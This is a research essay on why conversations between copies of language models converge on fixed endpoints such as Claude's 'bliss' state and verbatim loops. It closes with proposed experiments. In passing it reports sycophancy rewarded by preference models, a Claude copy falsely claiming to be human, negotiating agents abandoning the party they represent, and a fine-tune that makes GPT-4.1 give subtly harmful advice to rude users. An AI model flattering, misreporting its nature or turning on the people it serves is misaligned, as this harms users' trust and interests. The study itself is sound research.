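The loop and the architecture stayed the same, and the copies share most of their training text, so post-training must be able to change the endpoint.

Sharpening alone doesn't predict this sequence. Karouzos and colleagues found that preference training made single replies less varied, especially in the Instruct line, but in conversation it seems to have broken up the loops. The results may not be strictly comparable, because their study used a smaller model and different prompts. Still, a model could easily give similar answers to one question and be better at moving a conversation along. The reward in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning would also be a surprising source of contemplation, because it mostly depends on whether answers are correct.

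With only five runs per copy, four contemplative endings are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 28% and 99%. The released model seems to have had two, and chance could easily produce that difference. The evidence for the loops is stronger. One reader compressed the saved transcripts and found that those from supervised copies of the 32-billion-parameter Think line shrank by factors of 17 to 54, compared with about 16 after preference training. That measure doesn't single out step 6,000, though, since some files from step 1,000 shrank more.

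### Sycophancy

A reward can also favour sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people or flatter them. Ko and Geiping note that researchers generally trace it to training on human feedback, although it also appears in models trained with feedback based on written principles.

Suppose a model is equally likely to agree or to object, and raters give agreement an extra reward of 0.1. With β = 0.1, the formula raises the odds of agreement by a factor of e, so the model agrees 73% of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models, the networks that stand in for human raters during training, overvalued sycophancy compared with human preferences, as well as length, structure, jargon and vagueness. The tests covered only single questions in English.

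In self-play, if A praises an idea, B agrees and adds more praise, and A then agrees with that. Sycophancy would amplify whatever the models happen to be saying, but it would not determine the subject. It therefore fits the feedback explanation better than it explains why conversations reach any particular endpoint.

The evidence that sycophancy makes conversations converge is weak. Kong and colleagues made a small model less sycophantic, and its conversations stayed just as narrow. In one of the MATS researcher's runs, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 accused the other of deflecting and of controlling the conversation by seeming transparent. The accused copy conceded several points, and after more discussion of their own self-awareness they still ended with goodbyes and empty messages. So models can criticise each other and still end this way, though the concession could itself be sycophantic.

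With five biases to choose from, we could find a match for almost any ending, so matching the other biases to endpoints is weak evidence that they shaped the conversations. For example, GPT-5.2's specifications would match the biases towards structure and jargon, and Claude Opus 4's cosmic unity would match the bias towards vagueness.

### The Assistant Axis

Post-training also gives a model a default character, which may draw on stories and other text. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for this character inside the network.

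They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five different prompts for each role. For every role, they averaged the vectors in a middle layer over the answers in which the model really played it. They looked for the directions in which these averages differed most. The main direction had fantastical or theatrical characters at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other, and the roles' positions along it were similar in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end.

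The Assistant Axis is the average vector for default answers minus the average vector for all fully played roles. A reply's position on the axis is its projection onto this direction.

#### What happens when a model moves along it

Lu and colleagues changed the position directly by adding a multiple of the axis to the model's vectors as it wrote. They told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked for its name. It normally said it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. When they pushed it further, it wrote about praying to "the god of the code".

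When pushed to extremes along their main direction, Llama and Gemma shifted to a mystical, poetic style, while Qwen often claimed to be a person with a birthplace and a career. This direction is nearly the same in all three models, which shows that similar representations can produce different behaviour.

Conversations can cause the same movement without any intervention. The researchers had other models play human users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed near the assistant's end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

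The latest user message predicted the next reply's position well, explaining 53 to 77% of the variation, but it explained only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. The position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the model has just read, and practical questions could bring a drifting model back. In self-play, practical questions come up only if one of the copies asks them. Each copy reads a message from a model that may also have drifted, and replies in a similar way.

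To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which adjusts the vector h at several layers:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, taken to have length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ = 5 and the reply is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and moves the reply to 5. A reply at 7 stays where it is. With τ set to a typical value for the assistant, capping cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four standard tests. In a conversation about AI consciousness replayed with capping, Qwen hedged instead of endorsing the user's delusions.

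#### What the axis could explain

This suggests a plausible route to the blissful ending. An open prompt leads the copies to talk about their own nature, this talk moves them away from the assistant character, and some models' writing becomes mystical when they are far from it. The capping experiment also shows that a model's position on the axis affects what it writes and isn't just a by-product of the text.

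But none of the three models is a Claude model, and the partners were playing users rather than talking as themselves. The mystical style appeared under strong artificial pushes, which ordinary conversation may never match. Lu and colleagues did not test whether capping prevents the endings seen in self-play.

Drift away from the assistant end of the axis also can't explain every endpoint. GPT-5.2 ended up writing plans and offering to tailor them, which looks like assistant behaviour without a user to help. The supervised copies of OLMo looped on phrases such as "I'm here to assist". Measurements might well place these conversations at the assistant end throughout.

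### Do long conversations bring back the base model?

A rival explanation is that long conversations undo the effects of post-training. Assistants learn mostly from exchanges with users, which are very different from a 30-turn conversation between two assistants. On such unfamiliar input, the argument goes, a model loses its assistant character and reverts to the behaviour of its base model, which tends to repeat itself. The MATS researcher suggested this after seeing that OLMo's early supervised checkpoints repeated tokens much as a base model does.

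The weights don't change during a conversation, so "bring back" can only mean that the model's output comes to resemble the base model's. In the reward formula, if every possible reply in some context has the same reward, the factor exp(r(y)/β) is the same for all of them and cancels, which leaves π(y) = π_ref(y). A model trained to the exact optimum would therefore behave like its reference model in that context. But real training changes weights that the model uses in every context, so habits learned with users can carry over to conversations without a user.

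OLMo's results count against the strong version of the idea. Its saved copies come from the same base model, so if long conversations brought that model back, the copies should end up alike whatever their training stage. Instead they ended in verbatim loops, advancing stories or contemplation. Some of the supervised copies' loops had also begun by turn 2, too early for the length of the conversation to have caused them. The change across Claude generations is harder to interpret, because Anthropic may have changed the base model too.

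Comparing the endings with those of real base models is less conclusive. The example from Maiti and colleagues' base models had no farewells or offers of help, but those models weren't continuing 20 turns of polite assistant talk. A base model continues whatever document it is given, so after such a transcript it would probably write more polite assistant talk. The phrase "I'm here to assist" in a late message therefore doesn't prove that post-training still determines what the model writes.

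The Assistant Axis doesn't support the idea that a model moving away from the assistant is moving towards the base model. The base model contains both ends of the axis, so a model that turns mystical has moved from one kind of character the base model can write to another. When Lu and colleagues pushed the base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 towards the assistant and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to", the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in terms of a spiritual purpose.

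A fairer comparison would give the base model the same transcript. The return would be real if the base model's probabilities for the next message grew steadily closer to the assistant's, and did so more than in equally long conversations with users. This result still wouldn't show whether the post-trained model's behaviour had changed or the shared transcript had simply become long enough for both models to make similar predictions.

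## Why the same transcript fits several explanations

Different histories can produce the same text, so the ending of a conversation is weak evidence about whether the model has returned to base-model behaviour. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the available observations fit several explanations about equally well. It affects all four candidate causes, and a toy example shows how it arises.

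### Two processes with the same agreement rate

Two speakers exchange goodbyes. In the copying process, the second speaker starts with its own phrase. At each exchange, it has a 10% chance of adopting the first speaker's phrase, which it then keeps. In the favourite process, the pair has a 10% chance at each exchange of switching to one fixed phrase, such as "Namaste", which both then keep.

In both processes, the chance that the speakers agree after t exchanges is 1 − 0.9^t, which is 41% after 5 exchanges, 65% after 10 and 88% after 20. A graph of agreement over time would look the same for both, however many conversations we recorded. If the first speaker also opened with "Namaste" every time, the final phrases would match too.

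Varying the opening word distinguishes the copying process from the favourite process. If one conversation opens with "Cheers" and another with "Farewell", the copying process ends each with its own opening word, while the favourite process ends both with "Namaste".

Transcripts don't show where a model's preference for a phrase came from. Suppose a finished model chooses between two phrases and picks "Namaste" 73% of the time. It may have learned that preference from its training text, with later training rewarding both phrases equally. Or it may have started out picking each phrase 50% of the time, and later training raised "Namaste" to 73% by giving it a reward 0.1 higher (with β = 0.1 in the reward formula). The finished models behave identically here, so no number of transcripts would be enough to distinguish the two histories.

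### How far a transcript can move the odds

We can quantify the problem with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the initial probability of each cause by the chance that this cause would produce what we saw, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. All the numbers below are illustrative. In the intervention, we delete earlier uses of a phrase from the context, and the phrase stops coming back.

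| Cause | At the start | Chance of the transcript | After the transcript | Chance of the intervention's result | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Training text | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Reward | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.19 |

The transcript hardly changes the probabilities of the three causes because it was likely under all of them, whereas the intervention changes them a lot because its likely result depended on the cause. The opposite result would have been just as useful. If the phrase had kept coming back, the probability of copying would have dropped to 0.07, with training text at 0.53 and reward at 0.40.

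More transcripts help only a little in choosing between the explanations. If we counted ten similar transcripts as ten independent pieces of evidence, the probability of the reward explanation would fall to 0.12, but copying and training text would still be tied at 0.44 each. Even that fall would be too large, because once we know that a model usually ends this way, another run of the same set-up mostly repeats what we know. In the interview with Bowman and Fish, one of them recalls a "surreal night" of reading transcripts and being startled by their consistency. That consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't favour one systematic cause over another.

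The calculation also assumes exactly one cause. If training text supplied the phrase and copying spread it, that combination would need its own row.

### Set-ups that produce or imitate convergence

Some apparent convergence comes from the experiment itself. In fixed-length runs, the models have to keep writing messages after they have said goodbye. Copies of Claude Opus 4 that could stop usually did so before the conversation reached emoji and silence.

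But an exit doesn't prevent every kind of convergence. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), models negotiated as customers and sellers of hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies, and both sides had a tool for ending the conversation. In 5 to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the subject, one side took on the other's role. One customer told the hotel, "I've saved that offer for you", and asked if the hotel needed help with anything else. The change began at turn 7.6 on average.

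This has at least three possible explanations. The customer may be copying its partner's wording. It may be falling back on its assistant character, which is more like a hotel clerk than a guest. Or the chat template may be causing this behaviour by marking the customer's messages as the assistant's.

Most of the slips came from customers. If copying were the only cause, sellers should slip about as often. But this difference is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because the two sides used different models. The researchers tried 22 model settings as customers and only three as sellers.

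#### The system prompt

A vague system prompt could also explain the failure, so Shekkizhar and colleagues tried three versions. The most explicit one told the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests and wasn't responsible for the hotel's success. Gemini 2.5 Flash still slipped out of the customer role in 64 to 73% of conversations, depending on the version.

Making the agents state their role with every reply worked much better, and cut the rate to about 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models tested. This fits the researchers' suspicion that attention to the instructions fades, but a fresh reminder should also help a model that is falling back on its assistant character or misreading the template. The result of an intervention, like a transcript, can therefore fit several explanations. Refreshing the roles every few turns was a more direct test, but it disrupted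 the flow of the conversations.

In Ko and Geiping's debates, the system prompt told every model that it was in "a vibrant online discussion forum" and asked for thoughtful, insightful opinions. A shared instruction like this could make different models' messages more alike, but it can't by itself explain the differences between those messages.

#### The chat template

The dispute over Claude Opus 4.5's claim to be human shows how a template could produce what looks like an endpoint. A copy of the model wrote the label for the human's turn, added a note that the conversation was finished, and presented itself as a human facilitator. A commenter argued that the earlier talk of completion had confused the model, so it continued the transcript as a document. A human might well speak next in such a document, and once the model had written the human's label, it would naturally write as a human.

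The MATS researcher who ran the conversation gave the same text to Opus 4.5 again and asked whether it had been human all along. It answered yes, but when asked whether it was a human or Claude, it answered Claude. The researcher suspected role-play. The "yes" is weak evidence for any of these readings, because the claim to be human was already in the text the model was continuing. The researcher saw this claim arise in only one conversation, so there is little reason to call it an attractor.

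#### The common opening

A shared opening affects any measure of change over time. Ko and Geiping report that their self-play debates start in a shared region and then separate. But the spread of turn-1 messages across topics is the same, 0.3132, for six of their eight models. Replies written by six different models are unlikely to match to four decimal places, so "turn 1" is probably the opening line the program supplied to all of them.

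If so, the shared starting region is guaranteed, and the first step away from it shows only that the models write differently. Further separation in later turns would be better evidence that the differences grow during the conversation.

#### Embeddings

Embeddings, the vectors that represent messages, can move closer together while the models still disagree, as they did in Grok's debates.

The same transcripts can also look more or less convergent depending on how researchers measure them. Using full embeddings, Ko and Geiping found that messages from three of the eight models varied less across topics at the end than at the start. After they reduced the embeddings to two numbers per message for plotting, none of the models showed this decrease.

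Averaging can also make models appear to converge more than they do. Suppose two models end 10 units apart when each talks to itself. When they debate each other, one ends at −4 and the other at 4 on the first topic, and these positions are reversed on the second. They are 8 units apart both times, a contraction of 20%. If we average over topics first, both models average 0 and the contraction is 100%. In Ko and Geiping's data, averaging first gave a mean contraction of 44.0%, compared with 23.6% when endpoints were compared topic by topic. It also changed which model seemed to influence the other more in 7 of 17 pairs. Ko and Geiping use the topic-by-topic figures for their main claims.

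They also checked whether endpoints group by model or by topic, using a score that runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when groups overlap. The score was 0.066 for models and −0.032 for topics, and they conclude that the model matters and the topic doesn't. But they had already subtracted each topic's average, which gives all topics much the same centre, so the endpoints were unlikely to group by topic. The score for models is also very low, although it is too high to be due to chance.

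A more useful comparison leaves out the partner model. Off-axis drift averaged 0.817 in mixed-play, and it still averaged 0.752 when Ko and Geiping replaced each mixed-play endpoint with the same model's self-play endpoint on a different topic. Ordinary differences between topics are therefore large enough to account for most of the off-axis drift.

#### Model judges

Researchers often use a language model to label transcripts, and the choice of model can change the result. Shekkizhar and colleagues had four models label the same sample, and the share of conversations in which an agent was judged to have lost its role ranged from 28.0% (GPT-4o) to 46.2% (GPT-4.1). They used GPT-4o for their main results and suggest that the true rates may be higher.

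Their own check by human reviewers doesn't support that. The reviewers agreed with 87% of the cases GPT-4o flagged, and GPT-4o caught 95% of the cases they flagged, so it flagged slightly more conversations than they did. Correcting the 28.0% for the error rates from that check gives about 27%. The strictest judge therefore seems closest to the human reviewers, although they worked from the same written criteria as the judges.

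### From similar endings to a shared cause

When two models end up alike, there may be more than one cause. Ko and Geiping's debates generally became friendlier. Between the first and last few turns, the average agreement score rose from 0.279 to 0.688 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the score for rebuttals fell from 0.157 to 0.061.

One model might have become friendlier because training rewarded it for agreeing, another because it ran out of arguments, and a third because it learned from forum threads that long discussions end politely. If these three causes were equally likely, and each model's cause were independent of the other's, two models that ended alike would share a cause only a third of the time.

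The same feedback can also lead models to different topics, by amplifying an interest in maths in one and a spiritual lean in another. A GPT model that reportedly drifted towards maths problems when it talked to itself therefore wouldn't refute explanations based on the dynamics of conversation, although one reply to *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* argues that it would.

### Three explanations of one state

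The same post sets out three explanations for Claude's blissful conversations, starting with the one its author finds most plausible:

- In the first, the dynamics of conversation are responsible. Each speaker has a position that shifts with every message, and some property of the conversation, such as simplicity, increases until it reaches a maximum.
- The second is that the models prefer bliss. With no user to help, they can't satisfy their usual preferences, so they settle on a state that satisfies the ones they have left.
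- The third is that the models have hit a limit. Identical copies may confuse their identities, memory limits may push them towards language that needs less context, or an unanswerable question about their own consciousness may lead them to a philosophy in which everything is one.

The post's author cares which explanation is right because the implications for the models' welfare would be roughly neutral under the first, good under the second and bad under the third.

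All three explanations fit the published transcripts, and they aren't clearly alternatives to one another. If two copies of a model preferred bliss and moved slightly closer to it with every message, we would see the steady increase that the first explanation describes. Confusion between the copies could produce it too.

One part of the third explanation, confusion between identical copies, is easier to test. Claude also reached the blissful state in some conversations with an AI auditor, where the two sides had clearly different roles. The confusion therefore can't be necessary, though it might still make the state more likely.

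#### Asking the model

Anthropic explained the set-up to Claude Opus 4, showed it some of the transcripts and asked it to interpret them. Claude claimed wonder and surprise, but wrote that it recognised the pull towards philosophy. It described the conversations as positive, joyous states, if the copies experience anything at all, and concluded that the conversations should continue.

One commenter on the post takes this as near-proof that the models prefer bliss. Another objects that Claude probably has little insight into its own workings, and that calling a state joyous is different from steering towards it. The second commenter adds that it would be easy to construct other conversations that Claude would also call joyous but doesn't drift into.

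The objection is sound, because the Claude that interpreted the transcripts had not taken part in them and had to work from the text, like any other reader. It also had the same weights as the copies that did take part, so if they tended to use rapturous language, it would probably do so in a review too, whether that tendency came from training text, reward or something else. All the explanations predict a glowing review, so the review barely helps us choose between them.

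Claude's statements about itself also depend on how people ask. In interviews that Anthropic summarises, small changes in the prompt led it either to declare "I am a person" or to call itself a sophisticated pattern-matching system. Anthropic says it is unclear whether models can report accurately on their internal states. Opus 4.5 gave a false report of how a transcript came about when it answered "yes" to the question of whether it had been human. According to *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Claude can't explain the blissful conversations when asked directly.

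#### Reading a preference from the ending

A common endpoint isn't necessarily one that models prefer, since they may reach it often just because it is hard to leave. The favourite process at the start of this section had only a 10% chance of choosing "Namaste" in any one exchange, but it reached the phrase in 88% of conversations because the pair had many chances to start using it and none to stop.

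Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4's preferences separately by having it choose between pairs of tasks. It avoided harmful tasks, favoured free choice over fixed assignments and leaned slightly towards easier work, but showed no consistent preference for any topic. A guide to building a cheap water filter was among its favourites. The reply that doubted Claude's insight includes the objection that, if the copies were following their preferences, we might expect them to have designed water filters instead.

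That is a reasonable challenge but not a refutation. Another of the highest-rated tasks was writing a short poem about a complex philosophical concept, which is closer to the blissful conversations. Choosing a single task is also different from choosing what to say next after 20 turns. The copies that could leave ended their conversations before the blissful phase, which suggests they weren't strongly drawn to it, though they may not have foreseen where the conversation would go.

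Conversations with users don't show which explanation is right either. Anthropic screened 250,000 of them from early testing, and 0.71% contained signs of extreme happiness. About 70 of those (3.87%) were philosophical conversations about consciousness. So Claude does sometimes express joy when discussing consciousness, but users may have raised the topic, and successful troubleshooting also made it express joy.

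### What transcripts can rule out

Transcripts can still help test these explanations. If a supposed cause stays the same while the ending changes, it can't be the whole explanation, and if the ending appears without it, it isn't necessary.

OLMo's checkpoints share a base model, but their conversations end differently, so pretraining text and architecture can't be the full explanation. In *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, the Claude models' conversations have different main subjects, so the set-up can't be the full explanation either.

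Maiti and colleagues found verbatim loops in base models without a chat template or a shared opening, so neither is necessary for such loops. The template may still contribute to other endings, such as those in which two assistants keep saying goodbye.

Shekkizhar and colleagues' results also make it unlikely that agents lose their roles because they reason too little before replying. Models that reasoned before replying lost their roles in 32.7% of conversations at low effort, 32.8% at medium and 32.9% at high, compared with 37.7% for models that didn't reason.

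Such comparisons can only show that a factor is not the full explanation or is not required. For example, the pretraining text that OLMo's copies share may still have supplied the material for all of their endings.

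## Experiments that would separate the explanations

To find out which of the four causes matters, researchers need to change one of them and see whether conversations end differently. They should first check that the endpoint is an attractor, by trying different openings and disturbing conversations that have settled.

### Testing for an attractor

The openings should differ in subject and tone as well as wording. A good set would include a tax question, a quarrel, a bug in some code and an invitation to talk freely. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes one trial in a different format, with agents posting in forum threads modelled on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Claude began discussing consciousness there too, after turn 20. But the researcher built the threads from Moltbook's own prompts and some of its data, and conversations about consciousness are among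 the most upvoted on the site, so the openings may have introduced the subject.

The disturbance could work like this:

1. Run each conversation for 30 turns and save it.
2. Make several copies. Continue some of them unchanged, and in the others replace the next message with one on an unrelated subject, such as a slipping bicycle chain.
3. Leave that message in the transcript and run every copy for another 30 turns. (Kong and colleagues kept their inserted passages out of the models' memory, which made a return likely.)
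4. At every turn, have a judge who doesn't know which copies received the message decide whether the conversation is at its endpoint.

All copies of a conversation have the same history up to the disturbance, so any systematic difference afterwards comes from the inserted message.

Measuring how quickly a conversation returns after a disturbance would also let us estimate the gain g in the simple feedback equation, instead of making up a value as we have so far. When g is below 1, the effect of a disturbance is multiplied by g each turn. With g = 0.9, half of the effect is gone after about 7 turns, but with g = 0.98 that takes about 34, so a 30-turn follow-up could miss a slow return.

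In the closest experiment to this one, Kaplanski inserted text into GPT-4o-mini's loops. When the loop kept adding to a transcript, half of the runs ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed twins after about 40 tokens of text written to fit the conversation were inserted. But undisturbed pairs also ended in different clusters 35% of the time, and inserting up to 400 tokens raised that rate by at most about 32 percentage points. Unrelated neutral text had almost no effect, so a message about bicycle chains may be too easy a test, and some of the inserted messages should sound like a natural next turn.

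A run can also leave one endpoint without settling at another. When the loop kept its full history and 1,500 tokens were inserted, 75 to 80% of runs ended outside their original cluster, but only 51% ended in the cluster they had first jumped to.

Every set-up needs its own undisturbed pairs of runs for comparison. In Kaplanski's dialogue loop, five tokens of neutral text left 62% of runs in a different cluster, and more text raised that share only slightly. Because the effect levels off at five tokens, it is probably mostly ordinary variation between runs.

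If a conversation becomes ecstatic again after someone inserts a message about a bicycle, the cause could be the model or the transcript, since the 30 ecstatic messages still outnumber the inserted one. To separate these causes, another set of copies could keep only the inserted message and the few that follow it. If these copies become ecstatic again, something other than the old messages must be causing it.

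### What each explanation predicts

For each cause, the table gives the result we would expect if that cause alone explained most of the convergence. "Theme" means the subject or style of the ending, and "loops" means word-for-word repetition.

| Intervention | Feedback | Training text | Attention | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out or add a genre in pretraining | Conversations still drift, perhaps elsewhere | That genre's endpoint becomes rarer or more common | Loops remain | Little change if post-training stays the same |
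| Use a recurrent or state-space model instead of a transformer, with the same text | Conversations still drift | Same themes | Fewer or later loops | Same themes after the same post-training |
| Train again with new random seeds | Different endpoints if tiny differences grow | Same themes | As many loops | Same endpoint if training favours one solution |
| Give one base model several post-training recipes | Drift changes only if the lean or gain does | Same themes | As many loops | Different endpoints |
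| Disable induction heads, and random heads as a control | Slower drift if copying supplies the gain | Same themes | Loops stop, but only without the induction heads | Same themes |
| Hide or rewrite earlier turns | Drift stops or starts again | Theme depends on the remaining text | Loops stop once the repeated wording is gone | Theme appears even without the history |
| Replace the partner with scripted text | Weaker drift | Theme follows the script's genre | The model copies the script's phrases | Theme appears whatever the script |

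No single experiment in the table separates all four explanations. For example, researchers who give one base model several post-training recipes can't tell a change in the gain from a change in the model's favourite subject unless they also measure how fast the conversations drift.

The experiments in the last two rows take the least compute because they need no training. Rewriting earlier turns can also separate the effect of copying words from the effect of copying themes. If another program paraphrased every old message before the models read it, copying word for word would become much harder, but a theme could still grow. Replacing the old messages with equally long ones on other subjects would remove the theme as well.

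Researchers could save one side of a blissful conversation and send its messages, in order, to a fresh copy of the model. The messages would be as warm as before but would no longer respond to anything the copy wrote. If the copy's replies still became as ecstatic as in the original conversation, warm text would be enough to cause the change without mutual reinforcement. Repeating the test with messages from a dull conversation would show how far the model drifts without warm messages.

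### Changing the training text

Tice and colleagues provide a template for the first row. They changed only the text about AI in pretraining and then gave all four models identical post-training. A study of conversations could use the same design but change only the contemplative writing.

A study of repetition would need a different comparison model. To replace the text they filtered out, the researchers drew extra copies of documents they had kept, so about 46 billion of the filtered model's 500 billion main pretraining tokens were repeats. That does little harm in a study of good and bad choices, but a study of repetition shouldn't add repeated text to only one of its models. The comparison model should lose the same amount of randomly chosen text and have it replaced in the same way.

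Filtering takes a lot of computing time because the model has to be trained from scratch. Each of their models took about 20,000 chip-hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip for data centres. Adding text can take much less. When they added the documents about well-behaved AIs only in a final stage of one billion tokens, the finished assistant chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% they got by adding such documents throughout. At the same speed per token, training on a billion tokens takes about 36 hours on one chip.

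Fine-tuning on a smaller amount of text can also change how an assistant behaves in conversation, even if the text is fiction with no AI in it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people helping each other. In 100 of them, the helper started giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The resulting assistant did the same in 16% of multi-turn chats with a rude user, but never when the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories only, the rate with a rude user was 0.9%.

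This method could test whether a genre affects self-play through the assistant's character. In another experiment, helpful characters talked about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The assistant mostly picked up the helpful characters' quirk. A new experiment could use one set of stories about helpful people whose idle chats turn contemplative, and another about dismissive people whose chats do the same. If the model learns only which kinds of text follow each other, both sets should make self-play more contemplative. If it learns what a character like the assistant would do, the stories about helpful people should have more effect.

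The quirks could also test Scott Alexander's idea that the most natural character for Claude is "kind of a hippie". *Story Imprinting* reports that characters from elite universities influenced the assistant more than otherwise identical characters from less selective ones. Researchers could give fictional meditation teachers one quirk and fictional librarians another, and make both equally kind and helpful. If Alexander is right, a model whose long conversations end in bliss should pick up the meditation teachers' quirk more often than the librarians', and the difference should be smaller in a model whose conversations don't end that way.

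#### Tracing behaviour back to documents

Data attribution works in the opposite direction, starting from a behaviour and looking for the training examples responsible. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for induction heads. They used influence functions, which estimate how a measure of behaviour f would change if one training example z counted slightly more:

influence of z on f = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

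L(z) is the model's loss on the example. The gradients ∇L(z) and ∇f measure how the loss and the behaviour change as the weights change, and H measures the curvature of the training loss, which limits how far one example can move the weights.

Suppose a model has a single weight, H is 4, and raising the weight slightly lowers the loss on the example at a rate of 2 and raises f at a rate of 3. The influence is then −(−2) × ¼ × 3 = 1.5, so giving the example an extra weight of 0.01 in the training loss would raise f by about 0.015.

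The examples that most influenced induction heads were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML and strings of apparent garbage. Chen and colleagues then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Deleting the most influential examples (at most 10% of the total) delayed the heads, and duplicating them brought the heads forward. Deleting or duplicating random examples had little effect. But the heads eventually reached about the same strength in every case, and they still developed when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples during the critical period. Filtering out the most repetitive documents is therefore unlikely to produce a model that can't copy.

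The same method could trace a conversation's endpoint to training documents. Researchers could save a 20-turn conversation and define f as the log-probability of a contemplative reply minus that of an ordinary one. If meditation guides had the most influence on f, that would support the genre explanation. If transcripts of other chatbots did, that would suggest contamination. The influence scores are only estimates, so the researchers would still have to delete the most influential documents and retrain the model to check them. Chen and colleagues applied their method to OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but retraining models of that size was too expensive.

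*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) controls repetition more directly. It divides natural text into passages and selects them so that a chosen share has no repeated word pair. This avoids the broken grammar that deleting words would cause. But the passages were only 64 tokens long, shorter than many single messages.

### Changing the architecture

Recurrent models, including modern state-space models such as Mamba, read text one token at a time and summarise everything so far in a memory of fixed size. They have no attention heads, so they can't look up an earlier token directly. If attention causes the loops, conversations between these models should have fewer of them.

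There is evidence that transformers and state-space models copy differently. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Jelassi and colleagues whose title states that transformers are better than state-space models at copying. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) found that Mamba, a state-space model, recognises repeated patterns well but needs a longer context than a transformer before it can continue them, and that it gets better at continuing them as they repeat. A state-space model might therefore still fall into a loop, but later than a transformer would, so a short run could end before the loop begins.

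The best existing pair for this comparison is probably Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, each with 7 billion parameters. Olmo Hybrid combines attention with recurrent layers, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes the comparison between them, at 6 trillion training tokens, as "largely clean". The paper also reports fully controlled experiments on smaller models. A first experiment could run the 7-billion pair in self-play, which would take little compute. If both models looped equally often, attention could still be responsible, because the hybrid also has attention heads.

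The hybrid also needed far fewer tokens to reach the same loss and the same score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so it is the more capable model after equal amounts of training text. Researchers should compare the two designs twice, once after the same number of tokens and once at the same loss.

### Disabling attention heads

Earlier studies disabled induction heads to test pattern completion. The same intervention during self-play would show whether the heads keep conversations in loops.

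Researchers can find the copying heads by giving the model a repeated string of tokens, as Kong and colleagues did in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026). They used 1,000 common tokens and gave each head an induction score, the average attention it puts on the token that a copying head should pick. They disabled the highest-scoring heads first and compared the effect with that of disabling random heads from outside the top 300.

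The random heads should also come from the same layers, because damage to an early layer can affect all later layers. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) includes a control that draws heads from specific layers. It also compares ways of disabling a head, such as setting its output to zero or substituting another head's output. If the effect on conversations depends on the method, it may come from the unusual input to later layers rather than from the loss of copying.

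Testing one model family wouldn't be enough, because the same intervention can affect families differently. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that disabling induction heads made Llama worse at recognising sequences with a pattern. On sequences without a pattern, it had opposite effects on Llama and Qwen.

### A factorial experiment

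Testing one cause at a time can't show how the causes work together. A factorial experiment trains models with every combination of the factors. A small version could have two options for each:

- **Corpus:** ordinary web text, or the same text with contemplative writing replaced by travel writing.
- **Architecture:** a transformer, or a state-space model of the same size.
- **Post-training:** preference data that favours warm answers, or data that favours brief ones.

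Four pairings of corpus and architecture, each with two kinds of post-training, make eight combinations. Researchers would pretrain each pairing with six random seeds, which gives 24 base models. They would then make two assistants from each base model, one with each kind of post-training, for a total of 48. Running 62 conversations with each assistant would produce 2,976 conversations.

Everything else stays fixed: the number of parameters and training tokens, the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), the order of the shared documents, the chat template, the system prompts, the openings, the temperature and the number of turns. Both assistants in a pair come from the same base model, so any oddity of that model affects both sides of the post-training comparison.

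The compute needed is manageable if the models are small. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so scaling down from Tice and colleagues' models suggests that a model with a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, should take about 530 chip-hours. All 24 models would take less than 13,000 chip-hours, which is less than a single one of Tice and colleagues' runs. A pilot would have to confirm that models this small can hold a 30-turn conversation.

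Researchers should choose their measures in advance. The main ones would be the share of conversations that reach each endpoint, the share that fall into loops, the speed of drift and the rate of return after a disturbance. They should measure each model's induction score too, because changing the corpus may also change how well the model copies.

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) shows that part of this design is practical. It trained models of three sizes, up to a billion parameters, on four mixtures of data. It disabled either the 2% of attention heads in each layer that copied most or an equal number of random heads, and averaged the results over six seeds. It tested learning from examples in the prompt, so the post-training factor and the conversations would be new.

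#### Ruling out a general loss of ability

A damaged model might stop writing "Namaste" because it can no longer write a sentence. Each intervention therefore needs a control that does similar damage but leaves the suspected cause intact, such as disabling random attention heads or removing random training documents.

The changed models also need testing on general abilities. Tice and colleagues used seven tests, covering facts, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. The unchanged model averaged 0.49 and the others between 0.45 and 0.48, but with one training run for each model they couldn't tell how much of that difference was chance. Chen and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia text and recall of facts, and detected no harm from duplicating influential examples.

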